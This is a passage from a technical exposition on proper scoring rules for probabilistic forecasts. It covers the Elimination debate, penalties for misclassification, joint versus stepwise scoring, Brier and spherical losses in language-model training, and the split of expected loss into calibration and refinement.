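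They also give an example in which the true hypothesis starts with a good chance. The hypotheses are about the causes of autism, with probabilities of 0.45 for the truth, 0.5 for a rival and 0.05 for the theory that a vaccine is a cause. They report that the Brier loss rises from 0.555 to 0.562 when studies rule out the vaccine, but this rise comes from rounding the final probabilities to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, the loss falls slightly, to 0.554. Their general point still holds with slightly different numbers. If the probabilities start at 0.43, 0.52 and 0.05, the loss rises from 0.598 to 0.599.

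### Which sums can pass

Lewis and Fallis prove that a large class of additive losses must violate Elimination. Let s(q, y) be the loss for one outcome with reported probability q and truth value y. Suppose that the same s applies to every outcome, and that s is strictly proper and *symmetric*, meaning that it depends only on the distance between q and y, as squared loss and binary log loss do.

A forecaster who gives an event probability 1/2 must expect a lower loss from reporting 1/2 than from reporting 1:

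½s(½, 1) + ½s(½, 0) < ½s(1, 1) + ½s(1, 0)

By symmetry, s(½, 1) = s(½, 0) and s(1, 1) = s(0, 0), so

2s(½, 0) < s(1, 0) + s(0, 0)

Two false outcomes add less loss with probability 1/2 each than with probabilities 1 and 0. If outcome 1 is true, moving from (0, ½, ½) to (0, 1, 0) therefore raises the loss. When the losses are finite and continuous, the loss still rises if the true outcome has a tiny positive probability, which violates Elimination.

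They knew of no asymmetric loss that would avoid this problem. Pettigrew's enhanced log rule avoids it if the loss is summed only over the individual outcomes. Under that rule, a false outcome given probability q adds q to the loss, so two false outcomes at 1/2 each add the same amount as one at 1. For coherent forecasts, the total is categorical log loss plus 1, which never has this problem.

Whether the enhanced rule avoids this problem depends on which events are summed. If there are three outcomes and the sum covers every set of them, the rule equals the summed binary log loss over the outcomes plus 4, so it fails in the same cases. For example, suppose that outcome 1 is true and that evidence rules out outcome 3, starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. The loss rises from 9.97 to 11.84, mainly because the probability of the true event "outcome 1 or outcome 3" falls from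 0.505 to about 0.02. Giving the two-outcome events a small weight doesn't solve the problem, because their loss grows without limit as the true outcome's starting probability shrinks.

Some philosophers hope to use a single measure of accuracy to show both that probabilities must be coherent and that people must update them by conditioning on evidence. Lewis and Fallis argue that a measure must satisfy Elimination to justify the second requirement, and that no known measure justifies both. The enhanced rule over single outcomes can justify both when a forecast consists of one number per outcome. It doesn't help if a person also assigns separate probabilities to events such as "Tom or Harry did it", which a full defense of coherence has to cover.

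### Replies to Elimination

The most common reply is that the detective still does well on average. After learning that Harry is innocent, the detective gives Tom 1/4 and Dick 3/4. Under those probabilities, the old forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.67 and the new one has 0.375. The update raises the loss by 0.02 if Tom did it, but lowers it by 0.41 if Dick did. The new forecast has the lower expected loss under any strictly proper loss, because it matches the detective's current probabilities.

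Lewis and Fallis don't dispute this. They ask whether the forecast in fact became more accurate, given that Tom did it, and a measure of accuracy ought to reflect that correctly too. They also deny that the detective had bad luck with the evidence. Five heads in a row from a fair coin is misleading because it favors the false hypothesis that the coin is biased, whereas the evidence about Harry favors neither Tom nor Dick.

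The reply about averages is nearly sufficient for training, because a model is trained on many examples and the goal is to find the probabilities that minimize the average loss. Elimination matters more when someone uses a loss to judge a single forecast after the event, or to decide whether a forecaster made progress on one question.

#### Differences instead of ratios

Another reply is that the detective's forecast got worse in an important respect, because Tom's probability rose by 0.11 while Dick's rose by 0.32. Lewis and Fallis answer that the increases should be compared as ratios. Both probabilities grew by a factor of 7/4, which is what happens when evidence doesn't discriminate between two hypotheses.

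Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, develops the case for differences. Park's principle is that the loss must not rise if no wrong outcome gains more probability, in absolute terms, than the actual outcome does. Brier loss satisfies it. Let gᵢ be the change in outcome i's probability. The change in Brier loss is

−2gₖ + Σᵢ gᵢ(oldᵢ + newᵢ)

The old and new probabilities together add up to 2, and no gᵢ is larger than gₖ, so the sum is at most 2gₖ and the loss can't rise. Summed binary log loss also satisfies the principle, though the proof is longer.

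The spherical loss can get worse even when the actual outcome's lead over every other outcome holds or grows. Suppose the actual outcome's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.75, while the other two change from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.25 and 0. Its lead over the first stays at 0.5 and its lead over the second grows from 0.6 to 0.75, but the spherical score falls from 0.953 to 0.949. Anyone who prefers to compare probabilities by their differences would therefore keep Brier loss and reject spherical loss, and anyone who prefers ratios would do the opposite. Categorical log loss satisfies both principles.

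Park uses an example to explain the doubt about ratios. Someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, and a lottery will take place only if the card is a heart. In fact, the card is a heart and your ticket wins. You learn that the card isn't black, which doubles the probability of that true combination and also of a diamond. Park argues that the evidence supports "a heart, and my ticket wins" less than the simpler hypothesis "a diamond", so it isn't clear that your forecast has improved.

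Under Brier loss, whether the news raises or lowers the loss depends on the ticket's chance of winning if the lottery takes place. With a chance of 1/2, the loss falls from 1.094 to 0.875. With a chance of 1/100, it rises from 1.369 to 1.485. Park counts this sensitivity as an advantage. A supporter of Elimination could reply that the card gives no information about how the lottery would turn out, so the ticket's low chance of winning is no reason to call the news harmful. The example gives a reason to doubt the ratio principle but doesn't refute it.

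Park also proposes a much weaker version of Elimination, which applies only when the remaining outcomes have equal probabilities. For example, ruling out one of three equally likely suspects lowers the Brier loss from 0.667 to 0.5. Park claims that every strictly proper loss satisfies this version, but the proof assumes that the loss treats all outcomes alike. The lopsided loss d₂² − d₂d₃ + d₃², which is strictly proper but not truth-directed, violates it. If outcome 1 is true, going from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) raises that loss from 0.13 to 0.25.

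For losses that treat outcomes alike, the weaker version holds, but it doesn't cover the case of Tom, Dick and Harry. Lewis and Fallis add that equal probabilities are easily disturbed. After one piece of misleading evidence against the true hypothesis, clearing suspects can again increase the Brier loss.

#### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Elimination treats all false outcomes as equally false. Dunn objects that some are closer to the truth than others. Dunn's example uses three true propositions, say that the evening will be rainy, windy and cold. A forecaster gives probability 0.8 to "windy and cold but dry", which is wrong on one point, and 0.19 to "rainy, but neither windy nor cold", which is wrong on two. The forecaster divides the remaining 0.01 among three other combinations, including the true one.

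The forecaster then learns that it will rain. This rules out the favorite and moves most of its probability to the combination that is wrong on two points. The probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 1, but the probabilities of wind and of cold each fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn calls this a bad trade, but categorical log loss over the eight combinations falls from about 5.7 to 4.1.

Brier loss over the combinations rises, which seems right here, but the rise doesn't reflect how close the wrong combinations are to the true one. The forecaster gave two of the nearly correct combinations the same probability as the true one. If one of those had been true instead, the Brier loss would have risen by the same amount, even though the news would then have been an improvement. Dunn's solution is to give each proposition that people care about more weight in the score than the rest. When Brier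 loss is summed over rain, wind and cold alone, it rises from about 0.72 to 1.88 in the original case and falls from about 1.33 to 0.94 in the other.

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that no such adjustment can work, because propriety conflicts with a principle about closeness called Proximity. Applied to forecasts, Proximity implies that moving all the probability on wrong answers to one of the wrong answers closest to the truth never makes a forecast less accurate. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy. One forecaster is split evenly between "rain without wind" and "wind without rain", and another is certain of "rain without wind". Both answers are wrong on exactly one point, so by Proximity the certain forecaster is at least as accurate as the split one.

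If the loss adds equal symmetric terms for rain and wind, strict propriety requires the reverse, with the split forecaster getting the lower total loss. This follows from the same inequality that caused the trouble with Elimination. The split forecaster gives each of two true propositions a probability of 1/2, while the certain one gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Under Brier loss, the split forecaster's total is 0.5 and the certain one's is 1.

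Dunn responds by rejecting Proximity. Closeness to the truth is only one part of accuracy, and the forecaster who is certain has put all the probability on a false answer. Giving up Proximity to keep propriety seems reasonable, since a loss that satisfies Proximity must ignore overconfidence whenever the favored answer is nearly right.

Lewis and Fallis reply to Dunn that Elimination concerns only accuracy, and that a person may also value closeness. Closeness can't explain their original example, because Dick is no nearer to being Tom than Harry is. Lewis and colleagues test closeness on their historical cases, and it works for Ignaz Semmelweis, whose hand-washing experiments in the 1840s pointed to "cadaveric particles" as the cause of childbed fever. This theory was wrong but closer to the truth than the accepted theory of bad air, since doctors' hands did carry the disease. When only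 the propositions about hands and microbes and their negations count, the Brier loss falls from 3.26 to 1.96.

The idea fails for Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light in water, which ruled out Newton's particle theory and made Huygens's wave theory the favorite. Light has features of both waves and particles, so each theory was partly right. Weighting the two features raises the Brier loss from 1.31 to 1.90.

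#### Where to draw the line

Once both sides accept that concentrating probability on one falsehood can be bad, they disagree only about how bad. Lewis and Fallis argue that if Tom is guilty but has probability 0, moving from an even split between Dick and Harry to certainty in Dick must count as neither better nor worse. They revise Elimination to allow for this case, and the spherical score satisfies the revised version because it gives both forecasts 0.

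They admit that one consequence of this is "less intuitive". As the probability of the truth falls, concentrating on one falsehood does less harm, and when that probability reaches 0 it does none. Dunn thinks that certainty in the wrong suspect is worse than an even split between two wrong suspects, and Brier loss is also higher for the first, at 2 compared with 1.5. Elimination is plausible in ordinary cases, but near this extreme it requires a judgment that many people would reject. It is therefore a reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer categorical log or spherical loss for measuring progress on a single question.

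### Should a correct classification always score better?

People often use only a classifier's top answer. They may then want its loss to meet a further condition, *superiority*, which requires every correct forecast, meaning one that gave the actual outcome the highest probability, to have a lower loss than every incorrect one, even when the forecasts are for different examples.

Brier and log losses can both be lower for an incorrect classification than for a correct one. Suppose the first of three outcomes happens. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 classifies it correctly, with a Brier loss of 0.653 and a log loss of 1.079. A forecast of 0.49, 0.51 and 0 classifies it incorrectly, but its losses are only 0.520 and 0.713. To fix this, Ahmadian and colleagues proposed in 2025 adding a fixed penalty to the loss of every misclassified forecast.

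Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large the penalty has to be. With c outcomes, the worst correct forecast is barely better than uniform, so its Brier loss is close to 1 − 1/c and its log loss is close to ln c. The best incorrect forecast splits its probability almost evenly between the actual outcome and one rival. Its Brier loss is close to 1/2 and its log loss is close to ln 2. The penalty must close the gap between the two, which is

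(c − 2)/(2c) for Brier loss

ln(c/2) for log loss

Any value larger than the gap is sufficient. With two outcomes the gap is zero, because a forecast is correct exactly when it gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. The values in the 2025 proposal, 1 − 1/c and ln c, are larger than necessary.

| Outcomes | Brier: smallest | Brier: 2025 | Log: smallest | Log: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
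| 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 2.996 |

The software released with the 2025 proposal made the penalty even larger relative to the Brier loss. It divided the Brier loss by the number of outcomes but left the penalty unchanged, which for ten outcomes is equivalent to adding a penalty of 9 to the undivided loss. With a penalty that large, the loss is little more than a count of errors.

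The jump in the loss doesn't give forecasters a reason to misreport. The penalty is a multiple of zero-one loss, which is proper, so the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, though other reports may tie with it. Only the honest report minimizes the expected Brier or log loss, so only the honest report minimizes the expected total of the two.

This argument needs a fixed rule for ties. If a tie counted as correct for every outcome involved, a uniform forecast would never incur a penalty. For someone who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.62 plus half the penalty, while the uniform report has 0.667 and no penalty. The uniform report is better once the penalty exceeds about 0.093, well below the 0.667 of the 2025 proposal. Counting every tie as wrong also fails, because a forecaster who considers two outcomes equally likely would then report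 a slightly higher probability for one of them. Ahmadian puts the outcomes in a fixed order and lets the earliest one win any tie. Trained networks almost never produce exact ties, so the problem rarely affects results.

A penalty doesn't change how Brier loss treats the detective, who has the wrong top suspect both before and after clearing Harry. It does make the loss discontinuous, so the dominance theorem may no longer hold, as with Pruss's bonus for correct classification. The condition makes sense if only the top answer matters, but it may not if people act on the probabilities at various thresholds, since 0.49 on the truth can then be more useful than 0.34.

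Ahmadian also tested whether the size of the penalty matters in practice, using two ten-class image datasets under four conditions that included less training data and mislabeled examples. Ahmadian trained every network with ordinary categorical log loss and used the penalized losses only to choose which saved version to keep, because a fixed penalty contributes almost no gradient for training. The chosen versions were then compared by macro-F1, a classification measure that weights every class equally.

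Versions chosen with a penalty just above the minimum scored slightly lower than those chosen with the 2025 penalty. The average difference was 0.0036 for Brier loss, with a 95% interval from 0.0092 lower to 0.0020 higher, and the result for log loss was similar. For Brier loss, five of the eight combinations of dataset and condition showed no difference. A dataset with 47 classes, which Ahmadian added later, showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

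The experiment also couldn't show whether superiority itself helps. For comparison, Ahmadian included a mixture of Brier loss and error rate that was meant to reward correct answers without guaranteeing superiority, but it turned out to be a rescaled version of the penalized loss.

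## Scoring sequences and joint outcomes

Forecasts of every match in a season, or every word in a text, can be scored separately and their losses added up. They can also be combined into a *joint* forecast, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of results, and scored once. The two methods give the same total under log loss but different totals under most other losses, sometimes by enough to change which of two forecasters does better.

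### Why log loss gives the same total

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

−ln q(x₁, …, x_T) = −ln q(x₁) − ln q(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln q(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

The left side is the log loss of the joint forecast, and the right side is the sum of the log losses of the successive conditional forecasts. Suppose a language model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it. The token losses are 1.609, 2.303 and 0.693, which add up to 4.605. The model gave the whole text a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, and −ln 0.01 is also 4.605. Training a language model token by token with log loss is therefore the same as training it on the log loss of whole texts.

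*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes the same point about human forecasters, whose log score is the same whether they predict two events in sequence or jointly.

### How Brier loss can reverse a ranking

Suppose two forecasters regard two events as independent, and both events happen. Forecaster F gave each event a probability of 0.5. Forecaster G gave the first 0.92 and the second 0.31.

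| Loss | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, added over the two events | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Brier loss on the four joint outcomes | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Log loss, added over the two events | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Log loss on the four joint outcomes | 1.39 | 1.25 |

G has a lower Brier loss than F when the squared errors are added event by event, because G's 0.92 for the first event lowers the loss slightly more than its 0.31 for the second raises it. For the joint forecast, F gave 0.25 to each of the four combinations. G gave 0.285 to both events happening, 0.635 to the first alone, 0.025 to the second alone and 0.055 to neither. Both events happened, so the 0.635 on a wrong combination adds 0.40 to G's joint Brier loss, and F does better. Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. G gave that combination more probability than F did, so G has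 the lower log loss whether the events are scored separately or jointly.

A forecaster who considers the events independent minimizes the expected Brier loss by reporting honestly under both procedures, so propriety gives no reason to trust one ranking over the other. In *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, Smith and Bickel object that under rules like the Brier score, a ranking depends on how somebody chose to do the scoring as well as on the information in the forecasts and what happened.

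### Why only log loss avoids the problem

Smith and Bickel propose additive and strongly additive scoring rules, which are strictly proper and score a joint distribution as a sum of scores for the associated marginal and conditional distributions. A *marginal* distribution is the forecast for one item, ignoring the others. They give methods for constructing additive rules, but prove that the logarithmic score is the only strongly additive one.

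Log loss is special because splitting a forecast into stages doesn't change the total loss. For example, a football forecast of 0.5 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for an away win can be split into a forecast of 0.5 for a home win and, if the home side doesn't win, 0.6 for a draw and 0.4 for an away win. If the match is a draw, the log losses of the two stages are 0.693 and 0.511, which add up to the one-stage loss of 1.204. The Brier losses of the two stages are 0.50 and 0.32, a total of 0.82, while the one-stage forecast has a Brier loss of 0.78.

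Suppose a strictly proper loss always gives the same total for one stage as for two, however we group the outcomes. If the home side wins, nothing is left to forecast at the second stage, so the loss can depend only on the probability of a home win. The same is true of a draw or an away win, because we could have singled out either one first. The loss is therefore local, and with three outcomes, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper loss that is local.

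Summing stepwise Brier losses still defines a loss for a joint forecast, but the total depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "animal" 0.6. If we ask about "dog" first, the squared loss is 0.49, and asking about "animal" next adds nothing because every dog is an animal. If we ask about "animal" first, the loss is 0.16, and the model's conditional probability of 0.5 for "dog" adds 0.25, for a total of 0.41.

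Another model, which gave each label a probability of 0.33, has a total loss of 0.449 in either order. It does better than the first model if "dog" is scored first and worse if "animal" is scored first. Under log loss, its total is 1.109 and the first model's is 1.204, regardless of order.

When software divides text into tokens, a word with probability 0.3 may be a single token in one vocabulary and two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, in another. Its log loss is 1.204 in both cases, but the sum of its per-token Brier losses generally changes. Total log loss, unlike summed Brier loss, can therefore be used to compare models with different vocabularies, provided each vocabulary allows only one division of a text into tokens.

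#### A weaker property for independent outcomes

Some losses agree with log loss on this point only when the forecast treats the outcomes as independent. In *Extensive scoring rules*, Parry (2016) calls a rule *extensive* if the score of independent outcomes is the sum of their separate scores, and constructs local rules with this property. The local loss for bell-curve forecasts given earlier, (x − m)²/(2v²) − 1/v, is half the *Hyvärinen score* and shows how much weaker this property is.

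Suppose two quantities are each forecast to have mean 0 and variance 1, and both turn out to be 0. If the forecast treats them as independent, this loss is −1 for each and −2 for the pair scored jointly. If the forecast gives them a squared correlation of ½, the variance of the second quantity given the first is ½. Scoring them one after the other then gives losses of −1 and −2, which sum to −3, but the joint loss is −4. The totals differ because the joint loss also depends on how the forecast for the second quantity shifts as the first changes, which the stepwise sum omits.

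The joint and stepwise versions of the Hyvärinen score typically compare models differently. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, treat this difference as useful because a statistician can pick whichever version is easier to compute or has better theoretical properties.

### What separate scores miss

When events are related, scoring each event's marginal probability differs greatly from scoring successive conditional forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both give rain a probability of 0.5 on Saturday and 0.5 on Sunday. One thinks the days are independent, and so gives each of the four combinations of wet and dry days a probability of 0.25. The other thinks that weather persists, and gives 0.45 to two wet days, 0.45 to two dry days and 0.05 to each mixed weekend.

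Scoring only the marginal probabilities for Saturday and Sunday gives these forecasters identical losses under any loss function, whatever the weather. But the first forecaster gives a 0.75 chance of at least one dry day and the second gives 0.55, which matters to someone planning a party that needs one.

Joint scoring gives the two forecasters different losses. If both days are wet, the forecaster who expects persistence has a joint Brier loss of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the other, and a log loss of 0.80, compared with 1.39. If only one day is wet, that forecaster does much worse, with a Brier loss of 1.31 and a log loss of 3.00. Stepwise scoring also gives them different losses, because the forecaster who expects persistence announces 0.9 or 0.1 for Sunday after seeing Saturday's weather.

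A loss summed over marginal probabilities is therefore proper for the joint forecast but not strictly proper. The same applies to a network with a separate sigmoid for each label on a photograph. The network can learn from this loss how often dogs and cars each appear in similar photographs, but not whether they tend to appear together. A language model avoids the problem because it conditions each token's probabilities on the tokens before it.

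*Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues, 2021) discusses two intermediate options for weather maps. One is to score the joint forecast within a small patch of the map, then slide the patch across the map and add up the scores. This tests whether the forecast captures how neighboring places vary together, but it isn't strictly proper because it misses relationships between distant places. The other is the *variogram score*, which compares the observed differences between pairs of places with the differences expected under the forecast. It isn't strictly proper either, because a forecast that is ten degrees too warm everywhere has the same differences between places as a correct one and so gets the same score.

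When one forecaster has a lower joint loss than another, we can't tell from the loss alone whether that forecaster was better at predicting the individual events or how they go together. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) addresses this problem for *copulas*, which describe the dependence between quantities separately from their marginal distributions. It replaces the single score with a pair of scores, where the second is compared only if forecasters tie on the first.

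### Is a stepwise total still proper?

A joint Brier loss is impractical for text. Computing it requires summing the squared probabilities of all possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. Even if that sum were easy to compute, the loss would barely distinguish better models from worse ones. One model might give the tokens of a 100-token text an average probability of 0.5 and another 0.1, but both would give the whole text a probability of almost exactly 0. Each model's loss would then be almost exactly 1, unless it put substantial probability on some other single text. Brier loss is therefore practical for text only when it is summed over smaller pieces, such as tokens.

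That sum is proper for the whole sequence if each step's loss is proper, and strictly proper if each step's loss is. Dawid and Musio call it the *prequential* score, short for predictive sequential, and the loss may even differ from step to step. To see why it works, write the expected total as

Σₜ E[expected loss of q(· | x₁, …, x_(t−1))]

where E averages over histories as often as they really occur. Strict propriety makes each term lowest only at the true conditional distributions, and by the chain rule, multiplying these together gives the true distribution over whole sequences. (Histories that never occur don't matter.)

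So per-token propriety carries over to whole texts, but this result concerns only the best possible forecast. The F and G example, which is also a two-step sequence, shows that the stepwise and joint versions of a loss can still rank imperfect forecasts differently.

Dawid and Musio also show why this matters less as a sequence grows, if one of the candidate models is the true distribution. The gap between a false model's total loss and the true model's has a systematic part, which never shrinks, and a random part, which averages zero. Under suitable conditions, the systematic part grows in proportion to the number of steps n, while the random part grows only slightly faster than √n, so the true model eventually has the lower total with probability 1. If both models are false, two strictly proper losses may never agree about which is better.

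Training on one long sequence raises a further difficulty, because its steps are not independent samples. For forecasts based on a fixed number of recent observations, Pacchiardi and colleagues prove that minimizing the observed total still leads to the minimizer of the expected total if distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent and its average behavior stabilizes over time.

### Training language models with Brier and spherical losses

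Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to text in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. They believed this was the first attempt to train text generators with a scoring rule other than the logarithmic one. For each token, they computed the Brier or spherical loss over the full vocabulary, then summed the losses over the text. This adds little computation because a softmax already produces all the probabilities.

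The researchers first trained translation and summarization models from scratch, using 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, 35.8 million English–French pairs and 311,000 news articles with summaries. Models trained with log loss learned fastest and ended with the best results on all three datasets. Spherical loss came second and Brier loss last. The researchers suggested that log loss provides a larger gradient early in training. They also used training settings that earlier work had chosen for log loss, so the comparison may understate how well the other losses can perform.

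Results were better when they trained with log loss first and switched to Brier or spherical loss for the last part of training, keeping the total number of steps the same. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human reference. For English to German, BLEU rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with Brier loss and to 28.07 with spherical loss. For English to French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with Brier loss and to 42.09 with spherical loss, though the gain with spherical loss was not statistically significant.

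They then trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, open language models from 2023, on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. The table gives average BLEU over four translation directions between English and German or Chinese.

| Loss in instruction training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Brier | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Spherical | 21.0 | 22.1 |

Brier loss also raised the smaller model's summarization scores by about 3 points on average, and spherical loss by about 2. On a set of open-ended questions, both losses did better than log loss overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, but log loss did better at writing, role-play and science questions.

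#### Better text or better probabilities?

These gains don't show that the models' probabilities improved. BLEU measures only the quality of the text a model produces, and Shao and colleagues generated that text by searching for high-probability sentences. A model could therefore score well even if its probabilities were badly exaggerated. For comparison, they also tested a loss that is improper by design and makes the model's distribution sharper than the data distribution. It too raised BLEU for English to German, from 27.61 to 27.80.

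They also tracked several scores during the later stage of training. Switching to Brier or spherical loss improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but made the log score much worse. The models assigned lower log probability to the reference translations even as their own translations improved. All three losses have the same ideal minimum, but a model that can't reach it has to accept a worse result on one to improve another. Shao and colleagues conclude that language models should be evaluated with several scores instead of log loss alone. That seems sensible, although a worse log score matters to anyone who needs the probabilities themselves.

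*Label smoothing* caused another complication. This common technique discourages overconfidence by training toward a slightly evened-out version of the data. With 100 possible tokens and a smoothing level of 0.1, a token that is certain to come next gets a target of 0.901, and each of the others gets 0.001. Log loss enforces these targets strictly, because a model that gives the other tokens probability 0 has an infinite expected loss. That model's expected Brier score, where higher is better, is 0.8020, compared with 0.8119 for a model that matches the targets. The corresponding spherical scores are 0.9010 and 0.9011, so the spherical score barely rewards smoothing.

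This weakness showed up on ten smaller translation datasets. When the initial log-loss training used no label smoothing, switching to Brier loss raised average BLEU from 32.81 to 33.44, and switching to spherical loss raised it to 33.75. With label smoothing, the average started at 33.91, and switching to unsmoothed Brier or spherical loss lowered it slightly. Smoothing the new losses and adding a logarithmic penalty for any token whose probability fell below its smoothed minimum raised the Brier and spherical averages to 34.49 and 34.43. The best results on these datasets therefore came from a mixture that included some log loss.

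Shao and colleagues also mention a 2022 approach by Stahlberg and Kumar that turns each choice of token into many yes-or-no predictions. With a proper loss for each prediction, it too leads to the right probabilities. It sums the losses over the predictions for each token and over the tokens in the text.

#### Later work

Later work has used other losses mainly where log loss is hard to apply or where a method works with any strictly proper loss. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) is an example of the second case. Its method alters the preceding text in several ways and scores the model's prediction of the true next token after each altered version. The main method uses log loss, and a supplement extends it to every strictly proper rule and works through Brier loss as an example.

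Log loss is hard to apply to models that generate continuous vectors instead of choosing from a list of tokens, because often nobody can calculate the probability density such a model gives to a particular vector. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains the generating part of its network with a strictly proper rule for this reason. Some rules need only samples from the model. One that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe is the *energy score*, which in its simplest form is

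2E|X − y| − E|X − X′|

where y is what happened, and X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast. The first term alone would be absolute loss, which rewards exaggeration. The second gives credit for spread and makes the rule proper. For a yes-or-no event with probability q that turns out to be true, the terms are 2(1 − q) and 2q(1 − q), and their difference is 2(1 − q)². That is the Brier loss over the event and its negation.

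*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) returns to squared loss on token probabilities, in models that generate text through continuous vectors, and analyzes how errors in those probabilities affect the vectors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) instead trains language models with a reward based on the final probability they state for a forecasting question. Each question has only one stated forecast to score, so the reward doesn't depend on how many tokens the model used to reach it.

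## Splitting expected loss into calibration and refinement

The expected value of any proper loss divides exactly into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far a model's probabilities are from how often things happen. The refinement part measures how little information the probabilities carry about particular cases, and it is high for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies but hardly vary from case to case. Two models can therefore have the same average loss for different reasons.

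A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early check from 1920, a table of 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low.

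### Deriving the split

Collect all the cases that received the same forecast q, and let c be the frequencies of the outcomes among them. The average loss over these cases equals the expected loss of someone who believes c but reports q. That is the loss from reporting c honestly, H(c), plus the excess expected loss d(c, q):

L(c; q) = d(c, q) + H(c)

Averaging over all the forecasts gives

average loss = average d(c, q) + average H(c)

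The average of d(c, q) is the calibration part. It is never negative because the loss is proper, and it is zero if every forecast q matches its frequencies c. The average of H(c) is the refinement part, the loss that would remain if the model reported those frequencies instead. The derivation works for any proper loss, whether or not it is additive over events.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 on ten days, and it rains on six of them. The squared loss (q − y)² is 0.04 on each wet day and 0.64 on each dry one, an average of 0.28. The calibration part is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, and the refinement part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Under log loss the average is 0.778, of which 0.105 is calibration and 0.673 is refinement.

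Silva Filho and colleagues trace the split for Brier loss to a 1963 paper by Sanders. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended it to proper losses in general in 1983. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) has a short proof.

### Uncertainty and resolution

The refinement part depends on how hard the events are to predict as well as on the model. To separate the two, let b be the overall frequencies, or *base rates*. A forecaster who always reports b has an average loss of H(b), called the *uncertainty*. In a group of cases with frequencies c, reporting b costs d(c, b) more than reporting c. The average of d(c, b) is the *resolution*, the amount that the model's grouping of cases could save. The refinement part is therefore the uncertainty minus the resolution, and

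average loss = calibration part − resolution + uncertainty

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this form from two outcomes to any finite number.

Suppose the same model also gave rain a probability of 0.2 on ten other days, and it rained on two of them. The base rate over the twenty days is 0.4. The table compares the model with a forecaster who says 0.4 every day.

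| Squared loss | Model | Always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration part | 0.02 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average loss | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Some writers call the refinement part "sharpness", but in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that word means the resolution, where higher is better.

### Why calibration alone is a poor target

The forecaster who always says 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but can't help the stallholder decide when to put up an awning, because the forecast is the same every day. The model is miscalibrated, but it separates wetter days from drier ones and has the lower loss. A network trained only for calibration could predict the base rate every time and learn nothing from its inputs.

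Refinement alone would also be a poor target. If a model swapped its probabilities for rain and no rain, it would still sort the days into the same groups, so the refinement part of its loss would not change. A proper loss penalizes both poor calibration and poor refinement.

Miscalibration is usually the easier fault to fix after training. Replacing the model's 0.8 with 0.6 lowers its average loss from 0.22 to 0.20. People estimate such corrections from examples kept out of training.

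An example from Silva Filho and colleagues shows how much correcting a model's probabilities can reduce its loss. A model forecasts ten cases with three possible outcomes. It gives four cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the outcomes happen three, one and zero times. It gives the other six cases 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the outcomes happen once, three times and twice. The Brier loss is 0.712, of which 0.195 is calibration loss and 0.517 is refinement loss. Correcting the probabilities removes the calibration loss and leaves 0.517. Always forecasting the base rates of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would give a loss of 0.64, which is better than the uncorrected model but worse than the corrected one.

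Correction can't lower the loss below 0.517, because it changes equal forecasts in the same way. But a model could use the inputs to separate the six cases with equal forecasts into two kinds. In two of them the first and second outcomes were equally likely, and in the other four the second and third were. A model that distinguished the two kinds and gave the right probabilities would have a loss of 0.45. The difference of 0.067 is the *grouping loss*, which comes from information that was in the inputs but not in the forecast. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) derives this division into miscalibration, grouping loss and irreducible loss for every proper loss. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) points out that the irreducible loss, here 0.45, is the same for every model that uses the same inputs.

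### Calibration with three or more outcomes

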